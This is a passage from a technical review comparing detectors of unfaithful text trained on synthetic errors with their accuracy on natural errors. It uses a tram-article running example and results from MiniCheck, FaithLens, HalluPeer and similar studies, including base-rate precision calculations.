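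The same team tested whether a classifier could identify the false summaries without seeing the source. If the false summaries were indistinguishable from human-written ones, it should be right half of the time. It was right 69% of the time on Falsesum and 82% of the time on FactCC's data. Falsesum's false summaries are therefore harder to identify from their text alone, but a detector trained on them can still learn a good deal from wording and general plausibility.

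### Instructions to a large model

Large language models made it possible to generate an error by asking for one. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used them less directly for their detector, MiniCheck, by keeping the claim and changing the source. Their data come from two procedures.

In claim-to-document construction, a large model splits a human-written claim into simple facts. For each fact, it writes two sentences that support the fact only together, then a document that contains both. Leaving out one of these sentences gives a second document that no longer supports the claim. Document-to-claim construction starts from a real document. The model summarizes a passage into a claim, a program deletes sentences from the passage, and the model checks which facts the remaining text still supports.

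In the tram article, the claim "The line will open three years after building began" needs both the first sentence, which dates the start of building to 2024, and the second, which gives 2027 for the opening. If the program deletes the first sentence, the claim becomes unsupported, though its wording stays the same. This is useful because the same claim appears with both labels, so the detector cannot learn to recognize the error from the claim's wording.

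*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on twelve datasets. Eleven come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims from summarization, question answering and dialogue. The twelfth, HoVer, has claims that require several steps of reasoning. MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters and 35,000 training examples, had an average macro-F1 of 80.7 (macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes). AlignScore, trained on 4.7 million examples from existing datasets, had 75.6.

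AlignScore has only 355 million parameters, so its size may explain some of that difference. FactCG, with 435 million parameters, is a fairer comparison. Its 52,000 training examples include claim-to-document and document-to-claim data, and it scored 78.2.

Newer pipelines prompt a model to write errors directly. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) describes one, the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator, which starts from Wikipedia passages. One model writes a task for each passage, such as a summary or a reasoning question, and a second model answers it. The second model then inserts an error into the answer, for example by replacing a detail or corrupting one reasoning step. The pipeline can also delete the relevant facts from the passage, much as MiniCheck's does.

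In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built HaluCheck, a dataset of about 42,000 pairs, in a similar way. They first studied which kinds of words language models get wrong, and found high error rates for numbers and dates. Their instructions to the editing model therefore name three kinds of error (misattribution, numerical deviation and detail invention) and three degrees, from obvious to subtle. The model returns both the original and the altered phrase, which shows where the error is.

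Applied to the tram article, instructions of these kinds might produce the following claims:

| Instruction | Claim | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credit a fact to someone else | "Chief engineer Tom Reyes said he would open the line in 2027." | Keller said it |
| Shift a number slightly | "Keller said she would open the line in 2028." | the article has 2027 |
| Corrupt a step of reasoning | "Building began in 2024 and the line opens in 2027, so the work will take four years." | the difference is three years |
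| Invent a detail | "Keller turned down her chief engineer's request for more time." | the article reports a request but no answer |

The error in the last claim is very different from BART's airport. BART had no access to the article, so it added something that a detector might catch just by looking for words missing from the source. The instructed model had the article and built on it. Keller, the engineer and the request all appear in the article, and a careless reader might even infer the refusal from the 2027 date. The error is in how the claim relates them, so a single label for the whole claim describes it better than labels for individual words.

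However, training on plausible errors has not consistently improved detectors. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 18,453 examples. Its macro-F1 rose from 61.3 to 68.5 on RAGTruth but fell from 76.3 to 75.9 on SummEval. With the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, training raised both scores by four to six points, though from lower starting levels.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter detector had a macro-F1 of 86.9 on RAGTruth when Si and colleagues tested it on separate claims, and 53.1 when Liu and colleagues tested it on whole answers to questions.

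Results for HaluCheck are worse. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 5,000 of its pairs, and both improved on HaluCheck's own test examples. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on AgentHallu, a set of 693 annotated records of AI agents at work. The two outside text tests also used generated errors, so the improvement on Chinese text isn't evidence that the models detect natural errors better. HaluCheck also tests faithfulness only in its agent examples, since its text examples test factuality and provide no source to consult.

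### Steering a model towards errors

Models trained to be accurate do not always produce convincing errors on request. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, intervene in the model's internal state instead. They take $N = 128$ unfaithful responses $x_i^+$ and as many faithful ones $x_i^-$ from RAGTruth, run them through a language model, and record the vector of activations $\mathbf{h}$ at each layer. In the simplest of their four methods, the average difference gives a direction for unfaithfulness:

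$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}(x_i^+) - \mathbf{h}(x_i^-)\right).$$

While the model answers a new question, the program adds $\lambda\mathbf{v}$ to its activations at every step, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Each steered answer counts as unfaithful. The team replaced 681 natural errors in a RAGTruth training set with steered ones, kept the 2,735 faithful responses, and trained a detector on the resulting set. They repeated the experiment for toxicity, sycophancy and a separate hallucination dataset.

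Steering gave a better detector than prompting for bad answers on three of the four concepts. But only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting, so a user who picked settings at random would probably have done worse than with prompting. Steering also needs 456 human-labeled examples per concept, including those used for tuning.

The failures occur partly because stronger steering produces more errors but also makes the text less coherent and more repetitive. Deshpande and colleagues measure repetition partly by how much a file of responses can be compressed. For unfaithfulness, the detector's AUROC peaked at a moderate steering strength. Across concepts, AUROC followed a combined score for success, coherence and diversity more consistently than a score for success and coherence alone.

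### Checking the examples

Somebody has to check the labels because no rule guarantees them. Utama and colleagues read 200 of Falsesum's intended false summaries and found that 86% of those with the intrinsic code and 81% of those with the extrinsic code were inconsistent. In the rest, the model had guessed the missing phrase correctly or picked an equivalent one. Only 65% of the summaries with the extrinsic code contained the intended type of error, because the model tended to copy phrases from the list.

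Falsesum's detector did well despite the wrong labels in its training data, but later pipelines use other models to screen examples before training. In the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator, two general models and two specialized detectors, one of them MiniCheck, evaluate every example, and the pipeline combines their results according to confidence. A separate score measures clarity and fluency.

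HaluCheck applies a stricter rule, rejecting an example if any of three models gives it a low grade. The three models come from different companies and also write the errors. In a manual check of 100 examples from each part of the dataset, about 98% of the alterations to text were valid. The figure was lower for agent records, at 92% in English and 84% in Chinese, presumably because an error in one step has to fit with everything that follows.

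Agreement between models does not prove that a label is right, because the judges may make the same mistake. A strict agreement rule also favours easy examples, because it discards subtle errors that the judges disagree about, although a detector might learn most from those.

The filters in FaithLens address both problems. Si and colleagues started from public data, including claim-to-document and document-to-claim examples, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Think write a verdict and an explanation for each. An example then had to pass three tests:

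- **Label correctness.** The model's verdict must match the label already in the dataset. Otherwise the program discards the example without trying to settle who was right.
- **Explanation quality.** The explanation must make the correct label more probable for the model that will become the detector. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability.
- **Diversity.** The example must help with a wide range of other cases. The program groups all examples by meaning and takes the most central member of each of $K$ groups as a probe. It then places the candidate $s$ in the prompt as a demonstration and measures the perplexity of each probe's correct label. It keeps $s$ if

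$$\left|\{\,i : \mathrm{PPL}(p_i \mid s) < \mathrm{PPL}(p_i)\,\}\right| \geq \frac{K}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}(p_i)$ is the perplexity for probe $p_i$ without the demonstration and $\mathrm{PPL}(p_i \mid s)$ is the perplexity with it. In other words, the candidate must help on at least half of the probes.

The diversity test is there because the label test can leave too many easy examples. It cannot bring back a correctly labelled hard case that DeepSeek got wrong, and there must be some of those, since DeepSeek's own average on the twelve datasets was 84.4. Together the filters reduced the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. Si and colleagues then retrained the detector with individual filters removed:

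| Filters used | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| None | 81.2 | 6.7 |

The label filter affects the average score most. Removing the diversity filter lowers the average by only 1.4 points but makes performance much more uneven across tasks. With all three filters, an 8-billion-parameter detector scored about the same as GPT-5.2 (86.1). Without reinforcement learning after the initial training, the detector scored 82.6.

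## How detectors trained on synthetic errors do on human-labelled ones

One way to measure the gap directly is to train a detector on synthetic errors, then test it on both unseen synthetic errors and human-labelled natural ones. Goyal and Durrett did this for news summaries in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They also checked whether the two sets contained the same kinds of errors.

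### Error types in real and synthetic summaries

Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by the part of the sentence that goes wrong. Entity errors concern names, dates and quantities. Event errors concern what happened and who did it, and noun phrase errors concern how the summary describes other things. Each category covers both intrinsic errors, which here means any misuse of material from the article, and extrinsic ones. For the tram article, the categories might look like this:

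| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Mayor Anna Reyes will open the line" | "Keller and Governor Paul Marsh will open the line" |
| Event | "Reyes said he would open the line in 2027" | "Keller held a press conference about the line" |
| Noun phrase | "Chief mayor Anna Keller will open the line" | "Keller will open the controversial line" |

A last category, "other", takes in repeated words and text too garbled to classify.

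They labelled 100 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles and 50 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from ten systems. They also labelled samples of two kinds of synthetic error, one made by following FactCC's rules and the other taken from the tenth-best paraphrases described in the previous section. On 50 summaries that both read, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong, and 84% of the time on the category of an error they had both marked.

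The two news collections had quite different errors. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. XSum treats the opening sentence of a BBC article as a summary of the rest. In an earlier count, about 75% of those sentences were noisy or unfaithful, so a model trained on them learns to add information that isn't in the article.

Only about 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries had an error, and most of these were intrinsic event errors that arose when a system shortened or fused sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produce intrinsic event errors almost only by swapping pronouns, so they barely cover the most common error in the dataset they were designed for.

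### Accuracy on both kinds of error

Goyal and Durrett then trained ELECTRA-based detectors of three designs, using 50,000 rule-made examples or 40,000 paraphrases for each collection. The first design classifies the whole summary at once, as FactCC does. The second, called DAE, classifies every grammatical link between two words and rejects the summary if any link lacks support. The third, DAE-Weak, also classifies links but learns only from labels for whole summaries, on the assumption that a summary is unfaithful exactly when at least one link lacks support.

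These are their balanced accuracies in percent:

| Training errors | Design | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, natural | XSum, synthetic | XSum, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made | Whole summary | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| Rule-made | DAE | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Rule-made | DAE-Weak | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
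| Paraphrases | DAE | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

Every detector scored above 90% on the synthetic errors. On natural errors, the detectors scored 64% to 77% for CNN/DailyMail and 51% to 54% for XSum, and the XSum scores are hardly better than guessing. The XSum labels are strict, since one unsupported word makes a summary unfaithful, but detectors can learn them. DAE reached 78.7% after training on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries.

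The synthetic scores were also a poor guide to choosing a design. Among the detectors trained on rule-made errors, the whole-summary design did best on synthetic errors in both collections and worst on natural ones, though the differences on synthetic errors were small.

During training on CNN/DailyMail, accuracy on held-out synthetic errors rose steadily, while accuracy on human-labelled development examples fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The fluctuations were larger with rule-made errors than with paraphrases. A developer could not identify a good checkpoint from the synthetic score alone. Goyal and Durrett used the human-labelled examples to choose the best checkpoint, so the CNN/DailyMail figures in the table are probably somewhat better than a team without labels could expect.

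### A corrector that left most real errors alone

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, trained BART to correct errors in summaries. After reading 100 real summaries, they chose the four most common kinds of error: wrong entities, numbers, dates and pronouns. They then inserted one such error into each of 85,583 of 287,227 reference summaries, about 30%, to match an estimate of how often real systems err. BART learned to restore the original summaries using the source articles. The corrector also serves as a detector, because any summary it edits is counted as inconsistent.

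For natural errors they used FactCC's test set:

| | Artificial errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries that the model edited | 95% | 19 of 62 (31%) |
| Unfaithful summaries that it repaired | 62% | 11 of 62 (18%) |
| Faithful summaries that it edited | 26% | 39 of 441 (9%) |

The model repaired 62% of artificial errors and 18% of natural ones. The true gap is probably wider, because repairs of artificial errors counted only if they reproduced the reference summary exactly, while any consistent result counted for natural errors.

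The model left most real summaries unchanged, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate were both lower than on the artificial test. The drop in false alarms would be odd if the model had simply become worse at the task. One likely reason it made so few edits is that the real summaries in this test stay close to the article's wording, while the artificial test used summaries that journalists had written in their own words. The paper reports a detection accuracy of 84% on artificial errors and a weighted accuracy of 66% on natural ones. The edit counts in its table imply a balanced accuracy on natural errors nearer 61%.

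Correcting some natural errors also required a larger change than any in the training data. After an attack that killed 147 people, 142 of them students, a summary said that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". The model changed 147 to 19, the correct number of critically injured people, but left "including 142 students" in the sentence.

Cao and colleagues chose their error types by looking at real errors, but that was evidently not enough. A study of arithmetic, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), collected 100 solutions in which a model had made a calculation error in a multiplication. Nearly all of those exact errors were also among the roughly 100,000 wrong steps injected in training, yet the model did not learn to correct itself. This is only an analogy, because correcting one's own work is a different skill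 from checking a text against a source.

### Training on one kind and testing on the other

CH-Wang and colleagues ran the comparison in both directions. Their detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text. Llama 2 13B processes the source and the response, which gives one vector $\mathbf{h}_j$ for each token $j$ of the response. The probe takes a weighted average of these vectors and turns it into a probability of error:

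$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\bar{\mathbf{h}}), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_j \alpha_j\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{h}_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{h}_k)}.$$

Training sets the vectors $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{q}$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The scores below come from combining probes at all the model's layers.

The natural errors are Llama 2's own. The synthetic ones differ by task:

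- **News summaries.** The examples come from BUMP, an existing dataset in which people edited reference summaries to make them unfaithful.
- **Dialogue.** Each reply has to rest on a given sentence. The team kept a human reply and had ChatGPT change the sentence, then fixed the failures by hand. A reply calling Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the century became an error once the source called him one of the least well known.
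- **Restaurant descriptions.** The team kept the description and removed or replaced a random selection of the attributes in the restaurant's record.

The table gives F1 for whole responses, with the training errors named first and the test errors second. The last column gives the F1 on natural errors for random guessing by a weighted coin flip, with the weight tuned by the team to maximize F1.

| Task | Natural → natural | Synthetic → natural | Natural → synthetic | Synthetic → synthetic | Tuned coin flip |
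|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Training on synthetic errors lowered F1 on natural errors by 0.09 to 0.19. The scores are easier to judge against a coin flip, because 70% of the natural dialogue responses contained an error but only 28% of the news summaries did. The probe scored 0.83 on dialogue, only 0.04 above the coin flip, and did no better than the coin flip on restaurant descriptions. Its score on news, 0.66, was the lowest of the three but the only one well above chance.

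The comparison also included the language model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote. This method needs examples of errors only to set a threshold, and it scored 0.64, 0.81 and 0.72 on the three tasks. The probes trained on synthetic errors scored within 0.02 of these scores on every task. FactCC, which was trained on articles from the same news collection, scored 0.51 on the news summaries.

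Probes trained on natural errors did well on synthetic dialogue and restaurant errors. For restaurants, they even scored higher on synthetic errors (0.94) than on natural ones (0.90). The synthetic restaurant errors were conspicuous because, on average, half of the attributes in the record had changed. A detector that can find natural errors can apparently find these too, but training on them does little to help it find natural ones.

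News summaries are the exception, with a score of 0.17. Half of those synthetic summaries were unfaithful, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. To score 0.17, the probe must have missed more than four in five of the errors. The team suggests that BUMP's annotation instructions may explain the low score, because they differed from the team's own. The synthetic training set for news was also smaller than the natural one. That may have lowered the 0.66, but it cannot account for the 0.17, because that probe was trained on the larger, natural set. The team matched the sizes for the other two tasks, so neither difference explains the drop on restaurant descriptions.

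The synthetic and natural sets also differed in error rate. Half of the synthetic responses in every task contained an error, and none of the natural sets had exactly that share. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers several generation tasks, detectors fine-tuned on one dataset tended to reproduce its error rate on whatever they were tested on. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where errors are natural but relatively sparse, flagged too little on datasets with more errors. Some of the loss between two datasets can therefore come from a difference in error rates rather than from the use of synthetic errors, and F1 at a single threshold cannot separate the two causes.

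### Translation

Machine translation research had a similar problem with its tests. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) use "hallucination" for a translation that is detached from its source, such as a sentence about a hotel's location when the German source complains about the price of bus tickets in Stockholm. Earlier studies had put the rate at 0.2% to 2%, so to get enough cases, researchers had disturbed the training data or the input, or had given the system texts from an unfamiliar field. They then tested detection methods on the results. These errors were provoked rather than inserted into the text, but the same objection applies, because nobody had shown that the methods worked on an undisturbed system.

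Guerreiro and colleagues trained an ordinary German-to-English system and scored about 1.3 million of its translations with each method. Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations that at least one method had flagged as suspicious. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had less serious errors and 294 were hallucinations.

One rule from the earlier work flags a translation if its overlap with a reference translation, measured in short strings of characters, is below 1%. It flagged only two of the 1.3 million translations. The best method was again the system's own confidence, which did as well as a strong quality measure that needs a reference translation. It beat the detector that Zhou and colleagues had trained on BART's rebuilt sentences, which scored each translation by the share of words it flagged. The examples came from the methods being tested, so the number of hallucinations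 that all of them missed is unknown.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke cite this critique in their 2026 Sinhala-to-English study, but they had no human-labelled errors with which to answer it. Their detector reached a word-level F1 of 0.84 on synthetic errors. They also tried combining it with two other signals, the translation system's confidence and a measure of similarity in meaning between source and translation. When they tuned the weights on synthetic data, confidence got a weight of zero.

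The signal that worked best on natural German-to-English hallucinations added nothing on synthetic Sinhala-to-English ones. The two datasets also differ in language and in what counts as an error, which in the Sinhala data can be a single wrong number. Even so, a team that chooses its method by testing on synthetic errors may well discard a useful signal.

The threshold is doubtful for a similar reason. It was chosen on synthetic validation data, where half the sentences contained an error and the best rule was to flag a sentence if the detector marked any word in it as wrong. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that thresholds set this way flag too much real output, where errors are far rarer. For one translation system, the detector flagged 129 of 1,485 sentences. Only 36 of those also had low similarity to the source, and the other 93 may be subtle errors or false alarms.

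### Newer comparisons

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, tested two detectors on injected and natural errors from the same 484 problems. Each problem describes a planning task in words, which must be turned into equations and then into computer code. An error might change "exactly two" in the description to "at most two" in the equations. Both detectors are prompted language models without special training, so the study covers synthetic errors used for testing rather than for training. One detector uses a single prompt, while the other, OptArgus, divides the work among several specialized prompts.

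Experts checked all the material, including the 484 correct solutions, 1,266 copies with one deliberate error each, and 6,292 solutions by 13 language models, of which 2,084 were faulty.

| Test | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that raised no alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Injected errors: first diagnosis in the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Injected errors: first diagnosis of exactly the right type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
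| Natural errors: F1 for faulty solutions | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the last row from the others doesn't give the size of the gap, because the detector has to identify the type of error on the injected test but only has to decide whether a solution contains an error on the natural one. The single prompt named the right broad category for almost three quarters of the injected errors, but on natural solutions its F1 was barely above the 0.50 that a detector would get by flagging every solution.

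Both tests ranked the two detectors in the same order, which counts in favour of using injected errors to compare designs. Injected errors are less suited to estimating an overall score, because their mix of error types is so different from that of natural errors. Errors in the objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize) make up 21% of the injected cases but less than 4% of the category labels on natural ones. Errors in the decision variables make up 28% of the injected cases and 46% of the labels on natural ones.

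Even the mix of natural errors depends on which models made them. One small model, Qwen3-4B, produced 397 of the 675 solutions with errors in the code. The team also could not cleanly inject 25 of the 83 error types on its list into any of the problems.

Results from less closely related tasks are mixed. *HalluGen* (2025) deals with image restoration, where a model may add details that the original measurement does not support. A detector trained only on synthetic errors had an AUROC of 0.73 on the output of real restoration models, well below its 0.91 on synthetic intrinsic errors but only slightly below its 0.77 on synthetic extrinsic ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained on errors injected into peer reviews found all 20 natural errors in 1,161 real reviews, but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%.

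### The case for synthetic tests

Many developers have no natural errors to test on. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had only faithful summaries and descriptions from production at the travel company Expedia. They used GPT-4o to rewrite individual sentences, either changing a fact or adding one from outside the source, and tested a range of detectors on the results.

They agree that natural errors are more valuable and that synthetic ones may not have the same distribution. But they argue that a new system should be tested before use, even though it has few recorded failures, and that programmers routinely invent difficult inputs to test their software. The sources in the Expedia data were also real, including long customer-service chats full of redundant turns, which academic test sets tend to lack.

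According to the paper, some of the invented errors were hard to detect. One source said that a pending card charge would be dropped automatically, but GPT-4 gave the top faithfulness score to a sentence saying that it would *not* be dropped. GPT-4 also nearly passed a description of a room as "mostly sound proof" when the source had called it soundproof. Other invented errors were absurd, such as describing a customer as being as content as Jane Goodall after her research on chimpanzees, and GPT-4 caught the absurd ones that the paper lists.

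Synthetic errors also let researchers control how many errors a text contains, which would be hard to do with natural errors. Jing and colleagues took 51 summaries of five sentences each and replaced one sentence after another with a false version. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average score fell from 4.90 to 3.23 after one replacement and to 2.26 after two. The average score from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the time, fell only from 5.00 to 4.65, even when all five sentences were false. This result is enough to show that Haiku was unfit for the job, even without a test on natural errors.

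This is a good argument for rejecting detectors that fail on synthetic errors, but a weaker one for trusting those that pass. Goyal and Durrett's detectors all scored above 90% on such a test, then performed close to chance on XSum. An error that fools GPT-4 may not resemble the errors that the company's own system will make.

The same caution applies to the team's fine-tuning results. They trained HHEM, a small open detector, on descriptions with invented additions. Its average error on the five-point scale fell from 1.22 to 0.56, lower than GPT-4's 0.66. Most of that improvement came from test sentences with the same kind of invented additions, where the error fell from 2.24 to 0.21. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on the faithful test sentences, which were real production text and so better indicate how the detector would behave in use.

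## Why accuracy on synthetic errors does not carry over

A detector trained on synthetic errors can be less accurate on natural ones for at least five reasons. The texts and error types may differ, errors may be rarer, people may use a different definition of an error, the errors may be distributed differently through the text, or the detector may have learned to recognize the corruption process instead of the errors. The right fix depends on the reason. For example, training on a wider range of synthetic errors does not address the many false alarms that occur because real errors are rare.

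Testing on held-out synthetic errors reveals none of these problems, because the test examples come from the same process as the training examples. The practice is still common in some fields. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys models that process medical messages, calls and handovers, and most of the studies it covers tested on synthetic text.

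### Inputs and error types

Covariate shift means the inputs change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. A detector's input is a source document and a claim, so the shift can be in the documents, the wording of the claims or the mix of errors.

Some natural errors have no synthetic counterpart. According to Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, Guerreiro and colleagues sorted hallucinated translations into oscillating ones, which keep repeating a phrase, and ones that are strongly or fully detached from the source. Swapping a few words in a correct translation produces neither kind.

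Other errors do appear in synthetic data, but in odd proportions. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 medical questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model wrote the wrong answers and could choose among four types of error, which worked better than assigning it one. It chose misreading the question in 76% of cases and inventing evidence in 0.5%. These proportions reflect the tendencies of one model under one prompt, and there is no reason to expect them in a medical chatbot's errors.

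A detector can also lose little or no accuracy when the documents change. In *HalluPeer*, the source is a scientific paper and the claims are statements in its peer reviews. The language model Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences from real reviews, following instructions for 205 fine-grained types of error, such as changing the year of a citation. The same model, fine-tuned as a detector on reviews from the ICLR conference, had an F1 of 0.86 on whole reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, against 0.90 for a detector trained on NeurIPS reviews. The detector trained on NeurIPS reviews did no worse on ICLR reviews than the one trained on them. However, both are machine-learning conferences, and the errors were made in the same way.

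One way to test for a shift in inputs is to train a classifier to distinguish synthetic claims from unlabelled outputs of the target system. If it does no better than chance, the inputs are alike in the ways that classifier can detect. If it succeeds, the difference may still be irrelevant, such as a change in date format. When some labelled natural errors are available, a more direct check is to compute the detector's recall separately for each type of error. If recall on each type is the same as on synthetic errors of that type, only the mix of error types has changed.

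### Base rates

When errors are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms, as *HalluPeer* also shows. Two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20 reviews (1.7%). Nobody planted these errors, but they came from human reviewers rather than a model. The detector trained on ICLR reviews flagged all 20, along with 252 of the 1,141 reviews without an error.

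If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Here the recall $r$ is 1 and the false-alarm rate $f$ is 252/1,141, or 22.1%. Precision is therefore 20/272, or about 7%. If half of the reviews had contained an error, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.221)$, or 82%.

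The loss can be split further because the team also used injected errors in NeurIPS reviews to test a detector trained on the same data. The detector had 87% precision and 85% recall. The published scores imply that about half of those reviews contained an error and that the false-alarm rate was about 13%.

| Test | Base rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | about 50% | 85% | 13% | 87% |
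| Real reviews, if half had an error | 50% | 100% | 22% | 82% |
| Real reviews as they are | 1.7% | 100% | 22% | 7% |

The detector's precision fell by 80 points when it moved to real reviews. The change in base rate accounts for 75 of those points, and the change in the detector's behavior accounts for the other five.

The perfect recall is less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on 20 cases. A detector with a true recall of 85% would find all 20 about 4% of the time. The counts are also for whole reviews, so they don't show whether the detector flagged a review because of its actual error.

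Training on injected errors did not cause the false alarms. Without that training, Qwen3-32B flagged 337 of the clean reviews and missed one of the errors. Claude Opus 4.7, which the team only prompted, found 17 of the 20 errors with three false alarms, for a precision of 85% at the same base rate. Rare errors are manageable if the false-alarm rate is low enough, as one can see by rewriting the formula in terms of odds:

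$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}.$$

Only the ratio $r/f$ depends on the detector. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated references, reports 4.0% precision for GPT-5.1 when 2% of references are fabricated, which implies a ratio of only about 2. The paper points out that detectors rank the same by precision at every base rate. That holds as long as $r$ and $f$ carry over, but in the peer-review test $f$ rose from 13% to 22%.

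The base rate of errors in the training data matters too. In *SHAM-Bench*, 96% of the training examples from the PsiloQA dataset contained an error, and a detector trained on them flagged far too much text in datasets where errors were sparse. Suppose a detector trained on balanced data gives a claim a 90% probability of error, or odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate in use is 1.7% and nothing else differs, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.017/0.983, which is a probability of about 13%.

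A developer can separate the effect of the base rate from other causes by comparing recall and false-alarm rates, instead of precision or F1, between the synthetic and real test sets. If each rate is the same on both sets, the difference in base rate explains any drop in precision or F1.

### What counts as an error

The label on an injected error records that the text was edited. A person labelling a real output has to decide whether the source supports it and whether a small discrepancy matters. The same claim can therefore get one label in synthetic data and another in real data, which cannot happen under covariate shift.

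The pipeline in *HalluPeer* has a model compare each edited sentence with the original and discards the edit if the two mean the same thing. The check does not compare the edit with the paper. In the tram example, "Keller said she would open the line in 2027" might become "Keller has named a year for the opening". This edit would pass the check and count as an error because the meaning has changed, even though the article fully supports it.

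Pandit and colleagues have a similar check, in which an inference model compares the wrong answer with the right one and rejects it only if each follows from the other. Two of their four error types don't require an unsupported statement. Their example of an incomplete answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria," in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Misread questions make up 76% of the dataset, and their example is an accurate description of vitamin C with nothing about whether high doses help patients with sepsis. Both are poor answers, but an annotator checking statements for support would pass them.

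Human judgments of real text are often borderline, unlike the labels on injected errors. *HalluPeer* ran its detector on 13,803 real reviews. Experts inspected 200 consecutive flags and confirmed 11. Some of the false alarms were exaggerated statements that reviewers had quoted from the paper under review, so they were faithful to the source even if the paper was wrong.

Several of the confirmed errors were borderline. One reviewer asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it at 0.2, and the experts noted that annotators often don't count questions as errors. Another reviewer praised a method as broadly applicable to other domains, although the paper had tested it only on image generation. Other confirmed errors were clear-cut, such as "phi-3" for the language model Phi-2 and "minimize" where the paper maximizes. Their close resemblance to injected errors is weak evidence that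 injection is realistic, because a detector trained on injected errors selected the cases.

The mismatch can be measured without natural errors if the annotators who will label real outputs also label a sample of synthetic examples, under the same guidelines and without seeing the automatic labels. The share of examples on which their labels differ from the automatic ones estimates how far the two labeling rules differ. Utama and colleagues did something similar when they checked Falsesum's labels by hand.

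### Errors without clean boundaries

An injected error usually occupies a single known span, with correct text on either side. Detectors learn to locate such spans very precisely. The fine-tuned *HalluPeer* detector reached an F1 of 0.86 on injected errors, even when a predicted span counted as correct only if both its ends matched exactly.

People are much less consistent when marking errors in real outputs. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps every annotator's marks. They treated one annotator's spans as a prediction and compared them with the majority of the others. Exact-match F1 was 0.29, while character-level F1 was 0.65. The annotators often agreed roughly on where the error was, but not on where it began and ended. The texts are too different from peer reviews for a direct comparison, but a detector can hardly match human boundaries to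 within a word if people disagree about where those boundaries are.

Natural errors also overlap. Many of the model-written solutions that Li and colleagues tested had errors in the equations and the code at once.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, argue that some errors have no specific location. They had a model inject one error into each of 300 correct medical statements and recorded its position. They also took 40 errors that they call natural and had three language models mark the wrong words. The models agreed closely, with an average pairwise F1 of 0.87, but a human expert who checked 18 of the marked spans accepted only one outright and one in part. In most cases the whole conclusion was reversed. For example, one answer about knee replacements claimed that the type of shin component made no significant difference to alignment and that the design of the thigh component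 was decisive, an error that can't be traced to any single phrase.

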